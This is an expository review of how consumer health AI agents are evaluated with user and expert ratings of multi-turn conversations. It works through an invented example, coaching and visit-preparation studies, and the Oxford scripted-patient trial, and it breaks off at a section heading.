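# Evaluating consumer health AI agents with user and expert judgements of multi-turn conversations

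## What is being judged, and why two kinds of judge are needed

A consumer health AI agent is a language-model system that members of the public consult about their own health, without a clinician in between. Users usually ask more than one question in a conversation. Evaluating such an agent means finding out whether these conversations help users and whether the health advice is sound. Researchers mostly do this by having people rate the conversations, so the result depends on who the raters are, what they read and which questions they answer.

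People ask these agents for very different kinds of help. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, analysed 1,370 real queries and 555 survey responses and found four broad kinds of request: general health knowledge, questions about one's own data (such as from a watch or a blood test), wellness advice, and symptoms. One of their sample questions is whether a blood pressure of 137 over 83 is fine.

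Many people use AI chatbots for health. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, 34% used them for at least one health reason (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 20% to understand lab results. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions.

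Research on reply quality began with single answers. From 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers had raters score a chatbot's reply to a patient's question alongside a physician's. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of AI in this kind of communication. In a large one, raters judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies.

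### An invented conversation

Single answers leave out whatever happens after the first reply. The following conversation is invented, to show what that can be.

A 56-year-old man writes that he has been waking at three in the morning for about a month. The agent gives him advice on sleep habits and asks how much coffee he drinks. He replies that he has two cups, both before noon. He adds that a machine at the pharmacy showed a blood pressure of 148 over 92, and he wonders whether poor sleep is the cause. The agent explains that poor sleep and higher blood pressure often go together, that one reading is not conclusive, and that he should measure at home every morning and evening for a week, while seated and rested. He then asks what to tell his doctor at his appointment in three weeks. The agent writes him a tidy list of the readings, the waking, and two questions about sleep. He thanks it,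 writes that he finally knows what to do, and rates the conversation five out of five.

The agent told the man nothing false, but it never asked about medicines. For five weeks he has been taking decongestant tablets for a blocked nose, and this kind can both keep people awake and raise blood pressure. He did not mention them because he does not think of a cold remedy as a medicine.

### The vocabulary of a rating study

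In a study, the *agent* is everything under test: the language model, its instructions and, often, its screen. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that users do not see. Two of them led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The third had minimal instructions and served as the *baseline*, the agent with which the others are compared. Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Among people who answered the survey, 74.0% of those who used the structured agents were satisfied, but so were 62.0% of those who used the baseline.

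A *turn* is one message from either side, although *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) counts a question and its reply as one turn. The *transcript* is the written record of all turns. A *direct user* holds the conversation and then rates it from experience. A *lay reader* has no health training and rates the transcript of somebody else's conversation. Experts, who may be clinicians or health coaches, also rate transcripts.

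*Blinding* means that raters do not know which agent they are rating. This is easy to arrange when raters read transcripts. For example, the three primary care physicians who rated conversations for Tan and colleagues knew neither the study design nor the model. Blinding is harder when people rate agents they have used themselves, because the agents can look different. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised, blinded comparison in which 130 people each talked to two agents about a health question of their own. One agent kept its current best answer in a separate column and the other did not, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the ratings reflect layout as well as behaviour.

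The *rubric* is the set of written questions and answer scales that raters use. A *Likert item* is a question with an ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. Tan and colleagues used Likert items for both clinicians and participants, then counted a 4 or 5 as positive. This is common, but it means the results reflect an improvement from 3 to 4 and miss one from 4 to 5. A *yes/no criterion* covers one checkable feature, which the rater marks as met or not met. An example is "The agent asked which medicines the user takes". The invented conversation fails this criterion, even if it might score well on a Likert item about the quality of the sleep advice. Raters can still disagree about whether a criterion is met. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations, and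 found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases.

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one agent to the other, and it depends on how ties are counted. In a small interview study by Sayres and colleagues, six people preferred the agent that asked more questions, three preferred the baseline and one had no preference. The first agent's win rate is 60% if the undecided person is included, 67% if that person is excluded, and 65% if a tie counts as half a win. The difference hardly matters with so few people, but in a large study with many ties it can greatly affect how good an agent looks.

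### Why a conversation is harder to rate than an answer

A rater can judge a single answer against one question, but in a conversation the question changes. The man in the example began with his sleep, went on to his blood pressure and ended with his appointment, and a rater has to decide which of these the agent should have addressed. Real users can move between even less related topics. One participant in the study by Sayres and colleagues first asked what the Prevnar vaccine protects against and later asked whether type 2 diabetes is reversible.

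The agent also has to judge when to ask and when to advise. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) offers a workable standard for the simple case. Its test removes the second half of a user's last message. A sound reply admits that information is missing, expresses uncertainty or asks a question, while a confident, definitive answer counts as unsafe. The invented conversation is harder because the man's messages looked complete, with no sign that he had left out the tablets.

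Models tend to answer too soon even when told to wait. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 written cases one piece at a time, with the diagnostic question at the top. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, and laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer. On cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-mini was right in 76.5% of its first answers and 94.8% of its final ones. Grading only the final answers would miss that a patient who stopped at the first one would have had a wrong diagnosis nearly one time in four. The models in this test could only wait for the next piece of evidence, whereas a consumer agent has to seek it out.

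People may not know what is worth sharing, so an agent may need to ask, but users do not always answer its questions. Sayres and colleagues found that eight of ten participants preferred an agent that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. In their next round, the replies were longer, the questions were placed less consistently, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions". A rater may therefore find the right question at the end of a long reply that the user skimmed, and has to decide whether to credit the agent with asking it.

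An early mistake or omission can also do damage later in the conversation. In the example, the failure to ask about medicines spoils the sleep advice and also leaves the man's tablets off the list for his doctor, who may then miss them too. Munnangi and Savage looked for this effect in 238 threads from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients. They put each patient's original question and follow-ups to five models in order, and an automatic judge (a language model that scores in place of a person) compared the replies with the physicians' answers. Wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn, and a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after an earlier one. Some of that clustering may come from threads that are hard throughout. The patients had also written their follow-ups in response to a physician's answer, not the model's, so the later questions may not have fitted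 the model's replies.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. In the general tasks of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), average performance was 90% when models had the full instructions at the start and 65% when the same information arrived over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that frontier models still had such a gap a year later, but that a new training method brought smaller models back to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. Estimates of the gap will therefore date quickly. Even if the gap closes, there is still reason to rate whole conversations, because the turn at which an agent should ask a necessary question varies. For example, an agent should always find out where a patient's abdominal pain is (*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, 2026), but it will do so at different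 points in different conversations. Under the rubric for conversational quality in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the judge accordingly assesses the cumulative pattern across the conversation rather than isolated replies.

### The argument for two kinds of judge

The case for collecting ratings from both users and experts runs as follows.

1. A consumer health agent is good only if it does something for the person using it and its health content is sound.
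2. Users know what they needed and whether they understood what they read.
3. Health experts can recognise medical content that is wrong or missing.
4. Neither group can reliably report what the other sees.

If all of this holds, an evaluation that relies on one group leaves half of the matter unmeasured.

Few people would dispute that users know their own needs and experts know medicine, but the claim that neither can replace the other needs more support. The man with the tablets could not mark the agent down for failing to ask a question he did not know was important. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. He would have said the same, as would anyone who could not tell that the advice they received was wrong. Users do catch some errors, mostly about themselves. One participant interviewed by Sayres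 and colleagues corrected the agent with "I'm a 56-year-old woman" and told it to be more specific.

A physician who read the man's transcript could not know about the tablets either, but she could see that nobody asked. She could also tell whether that mattered, which is a large part of what an expert adds. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinicians rated an AI system's interviews with 98 patients. They marked the family history as inadequate in four cases, but in 43 they considered its omission acceptable. A lay reader with a checklist could have counted the omissions but would have had trouble telling which were acceptable.

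The physician also cannot tell from the transcript whether the man understood "seated and rested", or whether measuring twice a day fits around his shifts. An experienced clinician may guess well, but Sayres and colleagues point out that nobody has established how closely after-the-fact raters match the preferences of the people who asked. They also describe an earlier experiment that casts doubt on relying on expert review of a model's answers. Models identified the conditions with high accuracy when given written medical scenarios directly. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to about the level of people with no model.

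Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' ratings of the same conversations, which is some direct evidence that the two groups see different things. This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the clinicians rated more than 90% of sessions positively for safety. With scores so close to the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), there was little variation that could correlate with the participants' ratings.

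A physician who consults the agent about her own poor sleep has both kinds of knowledge, but her conversation would not reveal the agent's failure to ask about the decongestant, because she would mention it in her first message. Sayres and colleagues excluded health professionals from their 130-person comparison.

A more serious objection, and a correct one, is that both kinds of rating are substitutes for what matters, which is whether people end up in better health or at least have a better appointment. Researchers should measure these outcomes where they can, but doing so is slow, and most participants drop out. Tan and colleagues sent a follow-up survey 14 days after each of their 866 conversations and received 95 responses, only 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician in the meantime.

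## Three studies in which users and experts judged the same conversations

Three Google studies collected user and expert ratings of the same conversations. A March 2025 study tested AI health coaches, an August 2025 study tested an agent that also reads data from watches and blood tests, and an October 2026 randomised trial tested agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. In all three, the researchers evaluated agents they had designed themselves, built on Google's Gemini models. That is a reason for some caution about the agents' good results, but the researchers had less at stake in whether users and experts agreed.

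### Five coaching agents

Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, interviewed 11 human sleep, fitness and life coaches with 4 to 46 years of experience. From the interviews, they identified a tension between making a recommendation and first learning more about the client, then built five agents that handle it differently.

Four of the agents each combined one of two sets of instructions with one of two ways of steering the conversation. The "Base" instructions tell the model to ask questions before it advises and to deal with one concern at a time. The "Expert" instructions add what the coaches recommended: find out what the user wants and why, ask about constraints such as time and money, paraphrase now and then, and make the user feel heard.

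The system steers by asking the model separate yes/no questions before each reply. For a *facilitative* agent, the questions are whether it knows enough to recommend something and whether the conversation has reached a good conclusion. For an *interrogative* agent, the questions are whether to ask a follow-up question and whether it is time for a recommendation. The fifth agent, *directive*, had only a short prompt to act as a helpful and concise health assistant, and it behaved much like an ordinary chatbot.

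Thirty-one people took part, 30 of them aged between 25 and 44. Each attended a 90-minute session and received $70 an hour. They each chose a scenario from a list of 33 or wrote their own. The most popular, with four people each, were reducing screen time and finding time for oneself despite work and family. Participants pasted the scenario's opening sentence into a chat with each of the five agents, in random order, and then talked freely. They were to treat every agent as a new coach and give each the same background. Each conversation continued until it ended naturally or the participant saw no point in going on. This produced 155 conversations, typically of eight or nine turns.

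These participants were direct users, but they did not always discuss their own problems. They were asked to pick a scenario they found relatable or could imagine being relevant, and to leave out personal health records. The conversations therefore include a lot about habits and motivation but little about medicine.

After each conversation, participants rated their overall satisfaction and answered 19 Likert items from four sets of questions:

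- The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (six items) covers matters such as whether the agent was engaging and handled feedback well.
- The Working Alliance Inventory (four items) covers whether the person and the coach have reached a shared understanding of what should change.
- The Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing (four items) covers whether the agent helped the person explore their own reasons for change and feel able to make it.
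- The SMART questions (five items) cover whether the agent helped set a goal that is specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound.

At the end of the session, participants also ranked all five agents.

### What the users preferred

The facilitative agents did best. The one with Expert instructions came first for 41.9% of participants and the one with Base instructions for 25.8%. Srinivas and colleagues define the win rate as the share of participants who ranked an agent first or second. With five agents, random ranking would give each of them 40%. The Expert-Facilitative agent had a win rate of 61.3%, the Base-Facilitative agent 58.1%, the directive agent 41.9%, the Base-Interrogative agent 35.5% and the Expert-Interrogative agent 3.2%. (One passage of the paper swaps the last two figures, but its other results support this order.)

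The most popular and least popular agents thus had the same Expert instructions but differed in how the system steered the conversation. Participants broke off 71.0% of their conversations with the Expert-Interrogative agent, compared with 16% to 19% for the facilitative agents. One participant said that all the questions, with a suggestion only at the end, made the conversation feel "one sided".

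Participants also ranked the agents on particular qualities. The Expert-Facilitative agent's win rate averaged 65.8% on substance, such as understanding the person's situation and giving relevant recommendations, compared with 51.6% for the Base-Facilitative agent. On style, such as tone and length, the Expert-Facilitative agent averaged 44.4% and the Base-Facilitative agent 57.4%. The difference was especially large for conciseness, where the Expert-Facilitative agent reached only 29.0%. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that substance matters more to users than style. The evidence points that way, but the two agents' overall win rates differed by only three percentage points, equivalent to one participant.

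The sample is also too small to support some of the more detailed findings. Among participants with moderate or extensive experience of chatbots, 29.2% ranked the directive agent first, while none of the less experienced participants did. Those percentages imply that the less experienced group had only seven people.

### How closely the coaches agreed with the users

Three of the 11 coaches then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same 19 items, reworded to ask about "the user". Srinivas and colleagues averaged the three coaches' scores for each transcript and compared the averages with the users' own scores. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement and an ICC near 0 means almost none.

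The ICC between users and coaches was 0.52 for usability, 0.48 for working alliance, 0.48 for goal-setting and 0.25 for motivational interviewing. In the paper, values above 0.4 count as fair agreement. On the first three questionnaires, a coach's rating of the transcript is therefore some guide to the user's rating, but not a reliable one.

Agreement on single items was mostly lower, because averaging several items reduces noise. It ranged from 0.12, for whether the agent helped the person explore the motivation behind their goal, to 0.50, for whether the agent handled feedback well. It was also low, at 0.13, for whether the agent showed belief in the person's ability to achieve the goal.

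The ICC between users and coaches was higher for usability than for goal-setting. It was only 0.22 for the item on whether the agent helped set clear criteria for measuring progress, although a reader can look for such criteria in the transcript. These figures do not quite fit Srinivas and colleagues' statement that agreement was highest on the more objective questions about goals.

Two features of the design probably raised the agreement. Averaging three coaches' ratings reduces the effect of each coach's quirks, so a single coach would likely have matched the users less well. The 155 conversations also included 31 with an agent that almost all participants disliked. If the coaches disliked it too, this alone would raise the ICC, even if the two groups ranked the better conversations differently.

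### Two of the agents compared directly

Heydari and colleagues used the same sessions to compare just two agents. Their Health Coach agent matches the description of the Expert-Facilitative agent, and their baseline, which had a general instruction to act as a helpful coach, corresponds to the directive agent. The win rate in this analysis is the share of comparisons in which raters ranked the Health Coach agent above the baseline, so chance is 50% rather than 40%. For each question, each of the 31 users made one comparison and each of the three coaches made 31. The coaches did not know which agent was which.

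| Question: which agent best... | Users who chose the Health Coach agent | Coaches' choices for the Health Coach agent |
|---|---|---|
| identified the goal and purpose | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| showed empathy and active listening | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| understood priorities and barriers | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| encouraged the user and built confidence | 48.4% | 69.9% |
| gave personal and relevant recommendations | 61.3% | 64.5% |
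| took up the user's feedback | 67.7% | 71.0% |

Users and coaches both preferred the Health Coach agent by fairly similar margins on five of the six questions. They differed on the sixth, which covered encouragement and confidence ("user empowerment" in the paper). Users were evenly split, while coaches chose the Health Coach agent seven times out of ten. Users were reporting which agent had made them feel more confident, whereas coaches had to infer which one had made the user feel more confident.

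This result is striking but fragile. The users' figure represents 15 people out of 31. Based on the paper's standard errors, the gap of 21.5 percentage points is only about twice its uncertainty, and it is the largest of six gaps, so some of it may be due to chance. The coaches' 93 choices came from only three people, whose advice had gone into the agent's instructions, so they may have favored the techniques they had recommended.

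The separate ratings of each conversation show a similar pattern on a wider set of questions. The Health Coach agent's advantage averaged 3.5% among users and 10.2% among coaches. Coaches seem to have been more impressed by its coaching than by its advice, since they were nearly evenly divided on which agent gave the best health recommendation, with 53.8% choosing the Health Coach agent. They also saw almost no difference in clarity between the agents.

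Users and coaches both preferred the baseline on one measure, helping the user measure progress. Users gave the baseline 61.3% of the possible score and the Health Coach agent 48.7%, while coaches gave the baseline 50.3% and the agent 46.7%. Heydari and colleagues changed the coaching instructions in response before their next test.

### The full Personal Health Agent test

That next test concerned a larger system, the Personal Health Agent, a research prototype in which an orchestrator model assigns each user message to one or more of three specialists. One specialist writes code to analyse the user's data, another supplies medical knowledge and the third is the revised Health Coach agent. Before replying, the system checks whether it is about to ask for information already in the data. For instance, it should not ask when someone usually goes to bed if their watch records it.

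The researchers compared this system with two baselines. The single-agent baseline is one model that can run code and search the web. In the parallel baseline, all three specialists answer every message independently, and another model merges their answers. All three systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

In this test, a simulated user held every conversation with the AI systems. A simulated user is a language model told to play a person with a given history and goal. Heydari and colleagues took 50 personas, which are profiles of people with their wearable data and blood tests, from an existing research dataset. The personas ranged from healthy people training for a goal to people with diabetes or high blood pressure. The researchers worked with primary care physicians to write a background story and health needs for each one. For each persona, the simulated user talked to each of the three systems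 until it determined that its needs had been met, which gave 150 conversation scripts.

In one published script, the simulated user plays a woman with diabetes who has recently left hospital and wants to lose weight and walk more. The conversation moves from her tiredness to her snoring, then to a possible sleep disorder, frozen meals and slow cookers. She ends by listing four things she will do and thanking the agent, which is a more orderly ending than most people would give.

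Heydari and colleagues chose scripts so that differences in waiting time, personal background and the direction of the conversation would not affect the comparison. This makes the test fairer in one sense, but it also hides the waiting time, which users would care about. On average, the Personal Health Agent took 205 seconds to respond, the parallel baseline 244 and the single agent 36. Someone who had to wait more than three minutes for each reply might well have preferred the single agent.

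#### The readers

Twenty people aged 20 to 44, all with experience of wearable devices, rated the scripts. They were lay readers, though the paper calls them end-users. For each persona, they read the background story and then the three scripts in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one. They were asked to consider how each turn made them feel, in instructions that began "Now, you will become the user!" They answered 18 questions about every script and then ranked the three systems. In total, they spent 500 hours giving 3,000 sets of ratings and 1,000 rankings.

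Five experts read the same 150 scripts and answered 24 questions about each. They had backgrounds in health coaching and digital health, and none was a physician. Three specialised in fitness, one in nutrition and one in sports. Their questions included whether the health information was accurate and whether the agent responded properly to warning signs, so the answers are coaches' opinions of medical content. Both groups were also told not to focus on numerical accuracy. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether the systems calculated correctly, even though data analysis was one of the main differences between the systems.

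#### The rankings

The table gives the lay readers' rankings by overall preference and the coaches' rankings by overall quality. Random ranking would put each of the three systems in each place a third of the time.

| System | Lay readers: first | Lay readers: second | Lay readers: last | Coaches: first | Coaches: second | Coaches: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent | 48.7% | 30.5% | 20.8% | 80.0% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
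| Parallel baseline | 24.8% | 36.7% | 38.6% | 15.6% | 59.3% | 25.2% |
| Single-agent baseline | 26.5% | 32.8% | 40.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 66.8% |

Lay readers and coaches both favoured the Personal Health Agent, the coaches far more consistently. They differed more sharply over the two baselines. Lay readers ranked these about equally, with a small difference well within chance, while coaches put the single agent last in two thirds of their rankings and the parallel baseline last in only a quarter. A developer choosing between them would have had a strong reason to build the more complicated parallel baseline only after seeing the coaches' rankings.

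Lay readers and coaches rated the Personal Health Agent's overall quality almost equally, but coaches rated the other two systems much lower than lay readers did, which helps explain the gap. Lay readers gave the Personal Health Agent 85.1% of the possible score, the parallel baseline 82.7% and the single agent 82.3%. Coaches gave them 84.8%, 70.8% and 65.2%, respectively.

#### Where the coaches saw a difference

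Coaches saw the greatest difference in whether the agent asked the clarifying questions a human expert would have. The Personal Health Agent scored 77.6% on this, the parallel baseline 49.4% and the single agent 38.6%. One coach called the single agent "purely transactional" and complained that the parallel baseline made sound suggestions without first asking the client anything. The systems were much closer on the accuracy of health information (87.4%, 81.1% and 81.8%, in the same order) and the response to warning signs (81.4%, 75.7% and 73.5%). The coaches' strong preference therefore reflects coaching skill more than medical soundness, and physicians might have ranked the systems differently.

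Lay readers did notice some differences in how fully the agents used the person's own data. They gave the Personal Health Agent 70.3%, the single agent 59.7% and the parallel baseline 54.9%, whereas coaches rated the latter two about the same.

Some of the differences between the groups may come from how the questions were worded. On user empowerment, lay readers scored all three systems between 84% and 86%, while coaches gave the Personal Health Agent 81.2% and the single agent only 48.9%. But lay readers rated whether the agent helped them talk about changing their behaviour and feel confident, while coaches rated whether it enabled the user to take charge of decisions. Wording is less likely to explain differences in the overall rankings, because the two groups' questions were more alike there.

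The coaches also spent longer on each script, about 22 minutes compared with 10 for lay readers, going by the reported hours. They had more questions to answer, but they may also have read more carefully, which could explain some of the apparent effect of expertise.

### The visit-preparation trial

In the trial by Tan and colleagues, the two structured agents followed a ten-step plan that covered the reason for the visit, what was likely to happen there, relevant medical history, questions for the doctor and what to do afterwards. One of them was also instructed to be concise, keeping replies under 70 words if possible. The baseline, called the control, was instructed to respond as it normally would, without giving medical advice. All three agents also wrote a summary that the person could take to the appointment, so the trial did not test the value of having a summary.

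#### From 5,960 people to 866 conversations

Between November 2025 and May 2026, 5,960 US adults who used the Google Health app on Android phones consented to take part. The researchers randomly assigned two people to each structured group for every one in the control group. They excluded people with known mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections and people who were pregnant.

Only 1,656 people started a conversation. They produced 1,957 conversations, of which the researchers removed 835 that were empty or not about health, 203 that people had entered by another route in the app, and 53 from people who were not eligible. That left 866 conversations from 802 people, 141 with the control and 725 with a structured agent. The average age was about 50, and women held 63% of the conversations. A third of the conversations were about a visit to a specialist, and about a fifth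 were about an annual check-up.

So much loss after randomisation weakens the comparison somewhat. Of the people who started a conversation, 50% of those with a structured agent remained in the analysis, compared with 42% of those with the control. The groups also came to differ in visit type, with 35.2% of the structured conversations concerning a specialist visit, compared with 22.7% of the control conversations. Tan and colleagues therefore adjusted the user results for visit type, disease area, age, sex and the topics covered.

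#### What each group rated

Users received a survey straight after the conversation and responded for 460 of the 866 conversations. The survey had five Likert items on how prepared users felt, whether they knew what to ask, whether they could make the most of the visit, how satisfied they were and whether they would use the tool again.

The physicians rated only completed conversations, those that had covered all the goals the person chose at the start. There were 500 of these, and the researchers drew a random sample from each group. After they removed ineligible sessions, 272 remained, 83 with the control and 189 with a structured agent. One of the three primary care physicians read each conversation side by side with its final summary.

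The physician gave each part of the preparation separate scores for safety, appropriateness and comprehensiveness. The parts were the questions the agent asked, what it told the person to expect, the health information, the suggested topics for the doctor and the summary. The physician also scored the topics and the summary for patient alignment, the study's term for how well they fitted the person's situation and goals. A conversation counts as positive on a criterion, such as safety, only if every part that applies scored 4 or 5 on it.

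#### Results by group

The table shows the share of conversations with a positive rating. It combines the results for the two structured agents, as the researchers did in their main analysis.

| Rated by | Measure | Control | Structured agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users | Confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Users | Confident of making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
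| Users | Satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Users | Likely to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| Physicians | Safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Physicians | Appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Physicians | Comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Physicians | Aligned with the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |

All five differences in the user ratings were statistically significant. After adjustment, only the differences in feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and being satisfied remained significant. The physicians' ratings differed significantly for comprehensiveness and patient alignment, but not for safety or appropriateness.

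In both groups, the agents' questions were the least complete part of the preparation. Physicians judged them sufficiently complete in 63.9% of control conversations and 74.6% of structured ones. Omissions of this kind spoiled the advice to the man with the decongestant tablets, and they remained common even in agents explicitly instructed to gather context.

The two structured agents did not differ significantly on any measure. With standard-length replies, 77.0% of users felt prepared, compared with 70.3% for concise replies. When the researchers compared the three agents separately, only the standard version was significantly better than the control on this item, though that analysis included fewer conversations. The physicians found the two versions almost equally comprehensive, at 66.3% and 68.0%.

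Two weeks later, a survey asked people who had seen a clinician whether the visit had matched what the agent led them to expect. In the structured group, 78.3% said it had, compared with 69.2% in the control group. The control group had only 13 people at that point, too few to tell whether the preparation helped.

The physicians' ratings may somewhat overstate the agents' quality, because they exclude the 42% of conversations that people left unfinished. Some of those people may have left because the agent was repetitive or unhelpful. As Tan and colleagues point out, the exclusion is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, since people abandoned the control and the structured agents at similar rates.

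#### No significant correlation between users and physicians

Tan and colleagues then asked whether users and physicians rated the same conversations highly. They could compare only the conversations that had both a survey response and a physician's rating, at most 272. For each pair of a survey item and a physician's score, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put the conversations in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. None of the correlations was significant.

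The researchers tested whether the correlation exceeded 0.3, the threshold they had set in advance for a moderate correlation, whereas the usual test is whether it differs from zero. Nearly all their estimates lay between -0.3 and 0.3. The trial therefore found no evidence of a moderate correlation, but a weak one could easily exist.

The ceiling effect was most extreme for the summaries. Every summary in the analysis received the top score for safety, which made it impossible to calculate a correlation. But high scores cannot fully explain the lack of significant correlations, because the physicians' scores for the completeness of the agent's questions varied a good deal and still did not correlate significantly with the user ratings.

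Users and physicians both preferred the structured agents but did not agree on individual conversations. These results are compatible because a structured plan can raise the average rating from both groups even if they like different conversations. A trial comparing two agents can therefore reach the same conclusion from either group's ratings, but a user's satisfaction with one conversation does little to predict how a physician would rate it.

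User and expert ratings matched more closely in the coaching study than in the visit-preparation trial, with ICCs of around 0.5 on three questionnaires, but the two results are not directly comparable. The coaches answered the same questions as the users, and the researchers averaged three coaches' ratings for each conversation. In the visit-preparation trial, users rated how prepared they felt while a single physician rated the agent's content, so the correlation might have been weak even if physicians and users had identical tastes.

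### Who rated what

The studies differ in who counted as a "user" or an "expert". Only the visit-preparation trial used physicians as experts, with one physician reading each conversation. The test with the most ratings per conversation had no direct users.

| Study | Who held the conversations | User-side ratings | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, five coaching agents | 31 direct users, 155 conversations | The same 31 people; each conversation rated once | Three health coaches; each conversation rated three times |
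| Heydari and colleagues, two of those agents | The same 31 direct users, 62 conversations | The same 31 people; each conversation rated once | The same three health coaches; each conversation rated three times |
| Heydari and colleagues, full Personal Health Agent test | A simulated user with 50 personas, 150 scripts | 20 lay readers; each script rated 20 times | Five health coaches; each script rated five times |
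| Tan and colleagues, visit preparation | 802 direct users, 866 conversations | Direct users; 460 conversations rated once | Three primary care physicians; 272 conversations rated once |

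## Where the conversations come from and how people are assigned to agents

The visit-preparation trial used people who had their own appointments, while a language model played every user in the full Personal Health Agent test. Two other common sources of conversations are people acting out a scripted patient and logs of a product already in use. The source limits what raters can learn from the conversations, however good their rubric is.

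### Four sources and a shortcut

People who consult an agent about their own health concerns bring details that researchers might not think to script, and they can give up if the agent annoys them. But researchers seldom know for certain what condition a user has. Users' problems also differ, so comparing agents fairly takes many users.

A scripted patient is a person who acts out a written case. Researchers know the right answer and can give every agent the same case. However, the actor is not in pain or afraid, and cannot truthfully answer a question that the script does not cover.

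A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations overnight, with the same history each time and no risk to anyone. Others can judge the transcripts, but there is no user judgement because the agent had no real person to help or confuse.

Logs show how people behave outside a study. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) used 10,965 real conversations with general-purpose chatbots to decide how much its simulated users should reveal in a first message. But logs often lack a rating or a health outcome, and the users aren't randomly assigned to agents. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively compared a questionnaire with a conversational tool that ran on the same reasoning engine, so a difference between the two may come from differences in the people who used them.

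A simpler method is to fix the earlier turns and grade only the next reply, as HealthBench does. Every model then responds to the same history, which makes the comparison well controlled, but the model did not create that history. If researchers fixed the invented conversation from the first section up to the man's question about his appointment, an agent could still earn credit for asking about medicines. The researchers would not learn whether it would have asked two turns earlier, or whether he would have answered.

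### The Oxford trial

The best-known test with scripted patients is the University of Oxford experiment that Sayres and colleagues cited as a reason not to rely on expert review alone. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 1,298 participants chosen to represent the UK adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

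VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one of the scripts, in which a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out. The script mentions that looking down is painful, but also that he drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished exams. The correct answer is that he has a bleed around the brain and should go to an emergency department at once.

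According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3% when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, which used no model, did better on conditions, identifying a relevant one in 47.0% of cases.

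GPT-4o identified a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases on its own (The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the results by model), but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Some participants had left out important facts. One, playing someone with gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Participants who used GPT-4o named a relevant condition at least 31 percentage points less often than it had mentioned one, because they often did not adopt the right suggestion. A physician reading the transcripts could detect the first drop, but researchers can detect the second only by asking participants what they concluded.

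These percentages are poor estimates for today's agents because all three models date from 2024, the researchers used them without a consumer product's system prompts, and the participants were acting. Even so, the participants' messages did not read like tidy case descriptions. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of the longest of the trial's 1,800 transcripts and found that users sometimes typed single words without introduction or changed the subject without explanation. This can be an efficient way to use a chatbot, though it would irritate a doctor.

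Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users. They told a language model to act as the patient, describe the scenario in lay terms, keep its messages short and use no medical knowledge. VentureBeat reports that the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. This was above the control group's 47.0%, whereas real people using the models scored below the control group, so the simulated result alone would have misled a developer.

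### Can simulated users stand in for people?

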